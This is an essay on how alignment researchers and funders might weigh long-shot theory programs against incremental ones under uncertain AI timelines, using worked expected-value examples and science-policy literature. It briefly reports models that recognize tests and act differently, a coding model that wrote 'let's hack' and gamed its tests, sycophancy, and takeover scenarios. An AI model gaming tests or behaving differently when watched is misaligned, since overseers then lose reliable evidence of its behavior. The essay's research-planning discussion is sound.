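# Choosing between moonshot and incremental research programs when timelines are uncertain

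## What the choice is and why alignment researchers face it

The choice is between moonshot research programs, which would solve the whole problem but will probably fail, and incremental programs, which will probably produce modest gains. How to divide effort between them is an old problem in science policy. It is harder in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, because researchers do not know how many years they have before their results come too late to be useful.

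A team of five might have to choose between two projects. The first would take two years and improve a test for misbehavior in current models. Developers test a model by putting it in situations where it could cheat or deceive and recording what it does, but some models now recognize these situations as tests and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 so often expressed awareness of being tested that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. The team would look for the cues that give a test away, remove them, and see whether behavior changes. It would very likely produce a better test that developers could use at once, but it would still have only a test, fitted to models like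 today's.

The second project would take eight years and would seek a theory that explains any model: why training on certain data produces a network that behaves one way and not another. People are really attempting this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is taking shape. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics they want it to resemble, and they hope it will give safety work a rigorous foundation. Part of their optimism comes from how open the system is to inspection. Researchers can record every number inside a neural network at every step of training, so what stands in the way is complexity and not secrecy. (The eight years are only illustrative, since nobody can schedule a theory.)

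A research program is a sustained line of work that keeps a core idea and revises its methods around it, roughly what the philosopher Imre Lakatos meant by the term. A *moonshot* is a program with a low chance of success and a very large benefit, most of which comes only if it succeeds. An *incremental program* is one whose steps each have a fair chance of a modest, usable gain. The theory is a moonshot and the better test is a step in an incremental program, though few real programs fit either definition exactly. For example, deep learning theorists have already given engineers a way to tune training settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one, as Simon and colleagues recount. That is a usable gain, but most of the benefit to alignment would probably require something much closer to the full theory.

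### Four properties that the words run together

The words "moonshot" and "incremental" each combine four things: the chance of success, the size of the payoff, the time until the payoff, and how soon a failure would show. Institutions that promote risky research disagree about whether such research must also be slow. An OECD paper, *Quantitative indicators for high-risk/high-reward research*, associates it with long time horizons. By contrast, X, the Google laboratory that calls itself a moonshot factory, requires in *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* that a project have at least a glimmer of hope of being achieved in five to ten years.

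A project's low chance of success is not evidence that its payoff would be large. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) separates what a project might find, how likely it is to find it, and what the finding would be worth. Franzoni and Stephan point out that risk and reward go together in financial markets because prices adjust until they do. Science has no such prices, so a project can be very unlikely to work and also not worth much if it does.

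A moonshot can also pay off through by-products, which are useful results other than its main goal. IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in the ice at the South Pole, is one of Franzoni and Stephan's main cases. Its builders first placed their instruments too shallow, in ice full of bubbles, and then realized that they had built the most sensitive supernova detector on the planet. Glaciologists also learned about deep ice from the drilling. A program that is likely to produce some by-products is a better bet than its chance of success suggests.

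How long a program takes is a separate matter from its payoff and its risk. The Human Genome Project had a large payoff and was nearly certain to succeed, but it was slow. When it began in 1990, the available techniques were already enough to guarantee eventual success. The open question was whether it could finish in the 15 years planned, and a working draft took ten. Research on the side effects of approved drugs can be slow too, with a more modest payoff. Franzoni and Stephan list it among the kinds of work with very little risk. Such a study will find something, and each finding will help some patients, but if a side effect takes ten years to appear, even skilled researchers can't find it in two.

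The property that gets the least attention is how soon failure shows, and even a very ambitious program can reveal failure early. X's Project Foghorn set out to make fuel from seawater at a price that could compete with gasoline within five to ten years. The chemistry worked, but X concluded that the fuel would cost too much and closed the project two years after starting it, according to Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change*. Because the goal included a price per gallon at the pump, the team could see that it was missing the goal long before anyone built a fuel industry.

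Alignment has a program of this kind too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to find explanations of neural networks automatically. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano gives his organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

A moonshot need not be new. The risky choice can be to continue with current work, as it was for James Allison. Franzoni and Stephan recount that in 1995 he identified a molecule on immune cells as a target for cancer treatment, and that he kept working on it while clinicians doubted the whole approach and drug companies showed no interest. The resulting drug was approved in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

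The team of five should therefore ask how soon it could learn that its theory is failing, because knowing only that it is a long shot doesn't help much. Suppose one version of the project has to predict some measurable fact about a small network by the end of the first year, and another produces nothing anyone can check until the eighth. Even if the two have the same chance of success and would be equally valuable if they succeeded, they are very different bets, because the first leaves seven years to try something else if it fails.

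### Alignment, timelines and the deadline

The word "alignment" has many definitions, and Casper and colleagues note that some of them conflict. The more demanding ones concern an AI's goals and values. Since scientists do not know whether current systems have coherent goals, most research deals with behavior.

Even that is hard, because developers cannot train directly on what they want, only on something measurable that differs from it. Rewarding a chatbot for answers that users approve of may produce one that panders to each user's opinions. In a case Casper and colleagues cite, a model doing programming work wrote "let's hack" and then found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems.

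Incremental work in alignment consists largely of finding failures like these and fixing them. Researchers pursue moonshots because they worry that the fixes will stop working once AI systems become so capable that people can no longer tell good behavior from a good imitation of it. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By his estimate, existing methods could probably do the job in principle. He grants that developers might still fail because they apply those methods badly, and he counts this among the main arguments against working on a project like his. The two camps can therefore agree on most of the facts and still disagree about which danger additional researchers should work on.

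The time available matters to both moonshot and incremental programs. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. The level must be stated because forecasters have different ones in mind, from AI that can do any remote job to AI that could seize power. People often quote a timeline as a single year, which hides most of what the forecaster believes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a wide distribution. His own 80% range for AI that transforms the world runs from three years to a hundred. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

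The *deadline* is the unknown date after which a result comes too late to help. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo explains why it may fall years before any famous milestone. In one of his examples, a developer has safely confined a superhuman system but does not know how to align it. Other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. It is already too late, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong. He adds that people may lose their influence gradually over several years, in which case there is no single date.

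Different kinds of research also seem to have different deadlines. *The Closing Window* (2026) names the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Once that happens, evidence meant to persuade governments is no longer useful, whatever the state of the technical work. Incremental results can also become outdated. A test built around the weaknesses of this year's models may be worth little in three years, while a sound theory would still be useful. People need time to take up any result, too. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, including a year or more after publication.

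Ordinary science policy mostly does without any of this. The OECD's *Effective policies to foster high-risk/high-reward research* warns that a country that neglects risky ideas may damage its long-term ability to compete and to solve national and global problems. Azoulay and Greenblatt observe that no science funder has ever boasted of backing low-risk, low-reward projects, yet almost everyone agrees that peer review penalizes risk. Their evidence suggests that the penalty is larger in novel areas and for novice researchers. If that is the problem, the natural remedy is for funders to take more risks and wait longer for results.

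A cure that takes twenty years to develop instead of ten loses ten years of use, which is a serious loss, but it is still valuable when it arrives. When research has a deadline, the same delay can make the main result worthless and leave only the by-products. How soon a project could succeed and how quickly its failure would show then matter about as much as its chance of success and the value of that success. The usual advice to take more risks is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how long it will take to learn whether the project has worked.

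These arguments don't settle the choice in favor of the two-year project. If the deadline turns out to be twenty years away, a field that did only two-year projects will have had time to develop the theory but won't have it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note, separates how likely a given timeline is from how much difference extra effort would make if it came true. An unlikely timeline can still deserve a good deal of work if extra effort would make enough difference in it.

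### Who is choosing

People who give advice about moonshots often don't say whom it is for. At least three kinds of people face the choice, and the right answer can differ between them.

A researcher has time for perhaps four or five long projects in a career, which is too few to count on the successes to make up for the failures. Someone who spends eight years on a theory that fails may have little to show the next employer, even if the attempt was a good idea. Kokotajlo says timelines come up often in career planning because a slow plan may produce results only after the point of no return. Training matters too, since a gifted mathematician and a gifted engineer have different odds of success on the same project.

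The leader of a research group chooses a direction for people who already have particular skills, and can change it later with some difficulty. Two leaders in alignment recently moved in opposite directions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favor of work it could check on today's models. The next year, Christiano returned to lead ARC's far more ambitious attempt to explain neural networks. Both may be right, because each was deciding what one group should do given what everyone else was already doing.

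A funder chooses a *portfolio*, which is the way a field or funder divides its effort among programs. If a funder backs ten unrelated moonshots, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. But each team still has a 90% chance of failing, so few researchers may want to join a portfolio that is sensible for the funder, unless the funder makes sure they can recover from an honest failure.

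Funders also have to know what the rest of the field is doing. Ord suspects that the people already working on AI's risks lean so far toward short timelines that they may have gone from hedging against an early arrival to betting on it. He says he is not sure, because the field's full range of work is hard to see.

### What could settle it

No experiment can settle the choice directly, because nobody can repeat the next twenty years with a different research program and compare the results. There are several kinds of evidence, each relevant to a different part of the question.

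History can show how ambitious programs end and what survives them. Hilbert's program to secure the foundations of mathematics, the expert systems that companies built from hand-written rules in the 1980s, and fusion power are well documented, and they ended, or have dragged on, in quite different ways. But these are only three cases, all famous, and none had the kind of deadline alignment may have. Statistical studies of research funding cover far more projects and can show whether funders avoid risk and what happens when they take it. However, these studies usually measure success by publications, citations or patents, which are weak evidence that a problem was solved.

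The closest cases are the decisions of alignment groups, several of which have stopped or redirected a program and publicly explained why. Their explanations help show what people in the field could see at the time, but groups are not neutral about their own decisions, and it is mostly too early to know which of them chose well.

Forecasts give the probability that the deadline falls in a given period, and counts of researchers show how many people already work on each approach. Researchers can then use these numbers in a formal model to compare a two-year project with an eight-year one. The model does not test whether the numbers are right, but it can show which of them the answer depends on and how far they would have to move before the team of five should change its choice.

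## The value of a slow bet when the deadline is uncertain

The simplest way to compare a two-year project with an eight-year one is to multiply three numbers:

value = chance of success × chance of finishing before the deadline × size of benefit

Dividing the result by the cost gives the value per unit of cost, which is what matters to a funder who could spend the same money on either program. For an eight-year project, the chance of finishing in time is the probability that the deadline is more than eight years away.

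Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deadline falls after year 2 with probability 0.8 and after year 8 with probability 0.35. An incremental program takes two years and has a 0.6 chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A moonshot takes eight years and has a 0.1 chance of cutting that risk by ten points.

| Program | Chance of success | Chance of finishing in time | Benefit (points) | Value (points) | Cost | Value per unit of cost |
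|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.48 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Moonshot | 0.1 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.044 |

The incremental program is ahead by almost two to one. Without a deadline, the moonshot would be ahead, 0.125 per unit to 0.1, so the incremental program leads only because of the deadline.

### What an early test is worth

Now suppose the moonshot team can spend the first of its 8 units on a first-year test that identifies three quarters of the moonshots that will fail and never stops one that would have succeeded. Out of 1,000 such moonshots, 900 will fail, and the test catches 675 of them. That leaves 325 moonshots, which each spend the remaining 7 units. The expected cost per moonshot is therefore 1 + 0.325 × 7 = 3.275 units. (This ignores the money a team would save by stopping if the deadline came early.) The value is still 0.35 points, so the value per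 unit rises to 0.107, and the moonshot now beats the incremental program.

The test doesn't make the moonshot more likely to succeed, but it means that failing uses few resources. A team that passes can also raise its estimate of success from 10% to about 31%.

If the other numbers stay the same, the moonshot keeps its lead as long as the test exposes at least 58% of the doomed projects. It also keeps its lead if the test catches three quarters of them and wrongly stops up to 30% of the good ones. But the test has to come early. If the team spends one unit a year and can't run the test until the end of year 4, the value per unit is only 0.066 and the incremental program is again the better choice. The case for ARC's work therefore depends heavily on Christiano's estimate of how soon ARC would discover that its approach was failing.

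Economists studied the same problem during the energy crisis of the 1970s and early 1980s, when the US government was considering a crash program to make liquid fuel from coal. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* that the government should ask whether the fuel looked good enough to justify one more round of study, rather than whether to build the industry.

Their argument works with only two stages, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a project is worth 10 on average, its first stage costs 2 and its second costs 10. As a single all-or-nothing decision it loses 2 on average, so nobody should fund it. But suppose the first stage reveals, with equal probability, that the project is worth 16 or 4. If it is worth 4, the funder stops and has lost 2. If it is worth 16, the funder pays 10 for the second stage and gains 6. That happens half the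 time, so it adds 3 on average, and subtracting the 2 for the first stage leaves an average profit of 1. The first stage is worth more when it can change the estimate by more.

When Weitzman and colleagues studied coal liquids, cost estimates ran from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their base case, a development program needing $10 billion in subsidies was worth starting even if the best estimate put the fuel as much as $11 a barrel above imported oil, because the government could stop if the news was bad. They suspected that three or four chances to stop would be nearly as good as an unlimited number. Roberts and Weitzman (1981) developed the general theory behind this in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*.

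Sometimes the long shot should go first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a company that could develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but would use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. The best plan is still to develop omega first, because the company can skip alpha if omega works and can still develop it if omega fails.

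A deadline takes away that last part. The plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, only slightly more than the 55.9 for the plan that starts with alpha, and Weitzman notes that his model leaves out a binding time horizon. In a footnote, he does allow for an accident that ends the search and destroys the rewards. If a deadline has that effect, a 1% chance of it in each period is enough to put alpha first. His result is a good reason to look at long shots early when time is plentiful, but it gives much less support to an eight-year alignment project.

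The advice to start with whatever is most likely to make the project fail does carry over. For the seawater-fuel team in X's *Tackle the Monkey First*, that was the price of the fuel. An alignment team that spends its first year on the easy parts of a theory may produce a lot of results and still not know whether the theory works.

All these figures measure value per unit of money, which suits a funder. A team whose main constraint is its own time should measure value per year instead. By that measure, the incremental program beats even the moonshot with a test, by 0.24 points a year to 0.107, provided the team can start another equally good incremental project afterwards. The incremental program looks expensive in the example only because it spends three units a year and the moonshot spends one.

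### How near the deadline has to be

Whether the moonshot with a test beats the incremental program depends only on the chance that a deadline that has not arrived by year 2 will not arrive before year 8. The moonshot is better if that chance is more than about 33%, and in the example it is 44%. Without the test, the chance would need to be 80%.

This is easier to understand if the chance of reaching the deadline is the same every year. The last three columns give value per unit of cost.

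| Chance of the deadline each year | Beyond year 2 | Beyond year 8 | Incremental | Moonshot, no test | Moonshot with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.239 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.081 | 0.054 | 0.131 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.083 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

With an early test, the incremental program ranks first again once the chance of the deadline arriving reaches about 17% a year, which puts the median deadline less than four years away. Without the test, this happens at under 4% a year, a median of nearly nineteen years. Two people who disagree about whether the median deadline is five or fifteen years away could therefore still agree to fund the moonshot if it has a good early test. Without one, both should prefer the incremental program.

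### Whether to do the work now or later

The example so far assumes that the work starts today. Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* argues that much of it shouldn't. Ord describes people as nearsighted about time. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn that a different kind mattered, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

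He thought three kinds of work were better done early: redirecting a field that is going the wrong way, making lasting improvements to skills or organizations, and increasing the labor available later. He suggested that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work. So he recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on these and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards.

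Ord's argument assumed there would be time. The surveys he used put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which he took to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. If the deadline could be only a few years away, there may be no time to do the research later, and the people a field recruits now may not finish their training in time. Ord also made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or which part of it to work on. A first-year test of a moonshot is research of this kind, so his argument counts much less against the program's first year than against the remaining seven.

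In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) answered Ord by starting from uncertainty about when a danger will arrive. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives in ten years, while many more will have a chance to work on one that arrives in forty. If each additional researcher adds less than the one before, a researcher's work should matter more for the earlier danger, because fewer people will work on it.

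He turned this into a model. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort should raise the chance of solving it by about the same amount. One more researcher is therefore worth ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth as much total work. To compare the value of work aimed at an early arrival of AI (within 20 years) with that of work aimed at a later one (20 to 70 years away), the model multiplies three ratios: how likely the early case is relative to the late one, how well people today can see what the early case needs relative to the late one, and how much work the late case will eventually receive relative to the early one.

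Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for the early case was about three times as valuable, although the early case was less than a quarter as likely.

The best reply to this is his own second model, in which research attracts more research, so a field that is 1% larger today might still be 1% larger when the deadline comes. If so, the comparison depends on how much work each case has already had, not on how much it will receive in total. His colleagues' median estimate of the ratio between those existing amounts was 3, which multiplied by 0.22 gives 0.66. This makes work for the late case worth about 1.5 times as much as work for the early one. He thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two models, and that neither kind of work was better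 by several orders of magnitude.

According to the two models, the choice between a moonshot and an incremental program depends partly on what a slow program does for its field while it is running. A theory group that trains ten good researchers in its first four years has done something useful even if the theory fails, unlike a group that works alone and publishes nothing until the eighth year.

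### Acting as if the deadline were near

Many people in AI safety go further than Cotton-Barratt and say researchers should plan as if timelines were short, even if they probably aren't, because extra work would make more difference, or have more *leverage*, if they were short. With a short timeline, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and it is easier to guess which companies and kinds of AI will matter.

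A calculation on the blog Multiplier shows how much giving more weight to earlier work can change a decision. In the example, a two-year master's degree in public policy would make a student 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. If 15% of the important decisions about AI come before 2029 and 45% come in the next eight years, the student gives up 15 percentage points and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth it. But if work before 2029 counts three times as much as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 counts a third as much, the years before 2029 have 44% of the total weight and the next eight years have 43%. The student would then give up 44 points to gain about 17. According to the essay, the weights are crudely adapted from answers to a somewhat different survey question and may be completely wrong.

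Leverage would also change the earlier example. The deadline falls between years 2 and 8 with probability 0.45, and in those cases only the incremental program delivers anything. If extra work matters 1.6 times as much in those cases as when the deadline comes later, the two programs are equally valuable, even with the moonshot's first-year test. If it matters three times as much, the incremental program is well ahead, at 0.17 to 0.107. So anyone who accepts a leverage factor much above 1.6 should prefer the incremental program on these numbers.

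Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the most careful reply. Longer timelines give a field time to grow and to understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, for example, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, doubling every three to seven years. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future it saves would be a good one, and a very fast transition may make that future worse by leaving a handful of people in control of everything. The two authors each estimated that, if there is no takeover, the future is worth about 30–50% more when AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than when it does so by 2027. By their figures, someone should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in that case.

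If the same correction held in the example, a leverage factor of 2 would shrink to between 1.3 and 1.5, and the moonshot would be ahead again. But Forethought still concludes that experienced people who can start direct work on takeover risk immediately probably have more leverage on short timelines, while funders should focus closer to 2035 because large amounts of money take years to spend well. Forethought also admits that its result could easily have been reversed if it had made its estimates on a different day. Ord accepted part of the leverage argument too in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, agreeing that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, though he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

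Research that takes many years however many people work on it cannot be put off just because it is meant for a late deadline. Some other research can wait, since a late deadline would leave time to do it afterwards.

### Work that more staff cannot hasten

*Parallel* work can be divided among people and done at the same time. In *serial* work, each step needs the result of the one before, just as builders can't put up the fifth floor before the fourth. Checking a model's behavior in a thousand situations is mostly parallel. Developing a theory is likely to be more serial, because researchers often can't state the next question until they have answered the last one.

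A rough formula for how long a project takes is

years needed = serial years + (person-years of parallel work ÷ number of staff)

Suppose the eight-year theory requires five years of serial work and 15 person-years of work that can be done in parallel. A team of five does the parallel part in three years, for a total of eight. Ten people would need six and a half years and fifty would need a little over five, but no team could finish in four, because the serial work alone takes five.

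This is why serial work should start early. Suppose a funder waits two years before starting the moonshot, and it finishes in year 10. If the yearly chance of the deadline arriving stays about what it was between years 2 and 8, the chance of finishing in time drops from 0.35 to about 0.27, and the program loses about a quarter of its value. In a purely parallel program, the funder could make up the two years by hiring more people. Here, hiring can shorten the three years of parallel work but not the five years of serial work. The funder should probably start the serial part now with a small team and add people when there is work to divide.

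Ord lists serial depth among the reasons for starting early, but he was less certain of it than of anything else in his essay. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how that compared with the danger of starting early on the wrong problem. In a program with five years of work that must be done in sequence, the first step may turn out to be a mistake, and all the later steps depend on it. An early test helps here too, by checking the first step before anyone builds on it.

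AI researchers may not remove the problem, even if a developer could run a million of them at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why. Two teams that do the same research produce one result between them, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces. Experiments also include steps that must happen in order. Training a model is partly a chain of computations in which each has to wait for the previous one, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making any single experiment faster.

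But AI could also shorten the steps. Trammell notes that faster chips would speed up each experiment, that AI systems may quickly acquire better judgment about which experiments to run, and that copies of one model can share everything they know without years of training. He expects a large but limited jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, and says hardly anyone has studied how fast that number rises. Nobody knows whether the five serial years would shrink to one by 2030, but if they would, there is much less reason to begin them today.

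### Where the formula is weakest

The most obvious weakness is that people make up the probabilities. In the example, the moonshot with a test falls behind if its chance of success is 7% instead of 10%, and no research leader can tell a 7% project from a 10% project. Estimates can differ by much more than that. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues put the probability ratio anywhere from 0.17 to 1.7, the ratio for how well people can see what is needed from 0.5 to 3, and the ratio of future work from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the three lowest estimates makes work for the early case worth about an eighth as much as work for the late one, while multiplying the three highest makes it worth about 150 times as much.

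The formula is still useful for finding which guesses matter. A team can't measure its chance of success, but it can write down what first-year result would show that its theory is wrong, and ask outsiders whether most bad theories would produce that result. If they say almost any theory would pass, the moonshot should get the untested figure of 0.044.

The formula also assigns no value to an unfinished moonshot, which is too low. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could be a starting point for AIs that do research, and that without one we would rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. In the comments, Charbel-Raphaël agrees that half a theory is better than nothing but guesses that short timelines cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. Another commenter, Nikola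 Jurkovic, points out that somebody has to decide to assign the AIs to that agenda, so one that the leading developers don't respect may never be pursued.

Suppose a theory that would have succeeded is worth one point instead of ten if the deadline arrives between years 2 and 8. This adds 0.1 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.045 points to the moonshot's value, which raises the figure without a test only from 0.044 to 0.049. Without a test, the moonshot would match the incremental program only if the unfinished theory were worth more than six points. Partial results improve the case for a moonshot, but in this example the early test improves it far more.

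The formula's remaining weakness is that it favors the incremental program. It counts the program's one-point benefit in full whenever the deadline comes after year 2, which assumes that a better test for misbehavior will work forever. Suppose instead that the test stops working after three years because the models have changed, and that the danger is concentrated around the deadline. The benefit then counts only if the deadline falls between years 2 and 5, which has a probability of about 0.27 if the yearly chance is steady over that period. The program's value drops from 0.48 points to 0.16, or 0.027 per unit of cost, which is lower than the figure for even the moonshot without a test.

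That is probably too pessimistic, since a developer who already has a good test can update it for much less than the first version cost, and a test may prevent some harm well before the deadline. A theory can also become outdated if developers stop building the kind of network it describes. But someone proposing an incremental program should have to say how long its results will last, just as someone proposing a moonshot should have to say how soon it could fail.

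## Why a field spreads its effort over several approaches

The calculations so far compare two programs as if everyone had to work on the same one. A team of five may have to choose, but a field with hundreds of researchers can run both programs and many others. It has three reasons to do so. The tenth person on an approach usually adds less than the first did. Trying several approaches shows people which ones work. And approaches that rest on different assumptions are less likely to all fail together.

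Acting on one of these reasons may not address the others, though it is easy to assume that it does. For example, a funder worried about crowding might split a large team into five small ones that use the same basic idea in different ways, but this would not reduce the risk that the idea is wrong.

### When a second bet helps

Suppose two programs each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. If their outcomes are independent, both fail 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the chance of at least one success is 19%. If their outcomes are fully correlated, they succeed or fail together, so the chance stays at 10% and the second program adds nothing. *Correlated failure* occurs when several programs fail together because they rest on the same assumption.

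When the benefits of different programs add up, variety in itself is worth nothing to a risk-neutral funder, who cares only about the average result. Suppose each of two programs has a 10% chance of success, and each success would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points regardless of what the other program achieves. Together they reduce the risk by two percentage points on average, whether or not their successes are correlated. Correlation only makes it more likely that both succeed or both fail.

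But two complete solutions to the same problem are worth little more than one. If the second success adds nothing, the pair of programs is worth 1.9 points when they are independent and 1 point when they are fully correlated, so even a risk-neutral funder should care about correlated failure. Diminishing returns and learning also remain reasons to spread effort, because both change the average result. The objection does show that an approach doesn't deserve a share of the money just because it is different.

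Correlation between programs can help when the field needs both to succeed, such as one that develops a way to train a model safely and another that develops a way to check that the training worked. If each has a 10% chance of success, both will succeed 1% of the time if they are independent and 10% of the time if they are fully correlated. A funder should therefore ask whether its programs are alternatives or parts of one plan before it pays for variety.

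Most real programs are somewhere between independent and fully correlated. Suppose ten teams are looking for a theory of neural networks, and all of them assume that what they learn from small networks will hold for large ones. The assumption has a 20% chance of being right, and if it is right, each team has a 50% chance of success. Each team then has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 20%, compared with 65% for ten independent teams. An eleventh team with the same assumption would add about a hundredth of a percentage point. A team that doesn't need the assumption would add four percentage points even if its own chance of success were only 5%, so it deserves the money more than the eleventh team, which has a 10% chance. Christiano's worry that existing alignment methods could break down together is similar, and more work on the same methods may not help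 much with it.

### The best split for a field

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) showed that, because of diminishing returns, a field can do better when some of its members use a method that each of them judges less promising. He imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing at structures and building models of them. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so everyone uses it, and nobody finds the structure if finding it requires model building.

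In Kitcher's first version, each extra person raises a method's chance of success by less than the one before:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of people using the method, p is a ceiling that no number of people can exceed, and k is how quickly the method responds to extra people. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed. If the better method has ceiling p₁, the worse one has ceiling p₂, and there are N people in all, the best number to put on the better method is

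n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k = 0.2, and the ceilings are 60% for crystallography and 30% for model building. If all 20 use crystallography, they have a 59% chance of finding the structure. If 12 use crystallography and 8 build models, the chance rises to 78.5%, even though those 8 are using a method they consider inferior. It rises because the twentieth crystallographer adds only about a quarter of a percentage point, while the first model builder adds more than five.

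With the same numbers, all the chemists should use crystallography if there are four or fewer. Researchers in a young field may be right to concentrate on one approach, but they may continue to do so for too long after the field has grown.

Kitcher's argument depends on the distinction between accepting an idea as true and *pursuing* it, which means working on it because it is promising. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations indicated that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they did, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

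Kitcher argued that ambition leads some researchers to choose the method with the worse odds. If a prize goes to whoever finds the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, a researcher may have a better chance of winning with a less crowded method. In the example, prize-seekers would settle at 15 on crystallography and 5 on models. That gives the field a 76% chance of finding the structure, slightly below the best possible and far above the 59% it gets when everyone picks the better method.

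Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, developed this into an explanation of how science gives out credit. The first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, even if a rival was only a week behind. Strevens argued that this rule, though it looks unfair, spreads researchers efficiently across approaches when any success after the first brings little extra benefit. Avoiding correlated failure is also most valuable under that condition.

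Credit can fail to draw people to a method that needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considered methods whose chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose it takes eight people to reach the ceiling. If all 20 chemists use crystallography, each has a 3% chance of the prize, and one who leaves to build models alone has only 1.3%, so nobody leaves. If three leave together, each has about 3.2%, and others then improve their chances by following, until six are building models. The field's chance of success rises from 60% to 85%. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can move several people at once can be useful. A funder who wants to revive a neglected approach in alignment might do better to pay for a whole team than for one fellowship.

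A more serious difficulty is that researchers have to know what everyone else is doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project of equal value. Each scientist was rewarded for raising the chance that a project succeeded, but could see only the choices of people within a certain distance on a grid 35 units wide. Once that distance fell to 12 units, most of them worked on the easier project, which was a bad mistake for a group of that size. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.

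This matters in alignment because, as Ord complained, the full range of the field's work is hard to see. A reliable count of who is working on what might improve how the field divides its effort more than another prize would. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that prizes for being first also discourage scientists from repeating one another's work. Alignment needs people to repeat that work because its methods may be needed to control dangerous systems.

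### Learning which approach works

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, but researchers usually have to discover them. Nelson studied this problem in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written for RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. He favored running several projects at once in the early, cheap stages of development. The case for this was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the full system's cost.

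Nelson published a fuller version in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts an example from it in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 it turns out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one plane and chooses a good design if it has one. Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once. Scherer added the option of building up to three, one after another, until one is good. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

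| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Chance of a plane by month 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 40% |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 64% |
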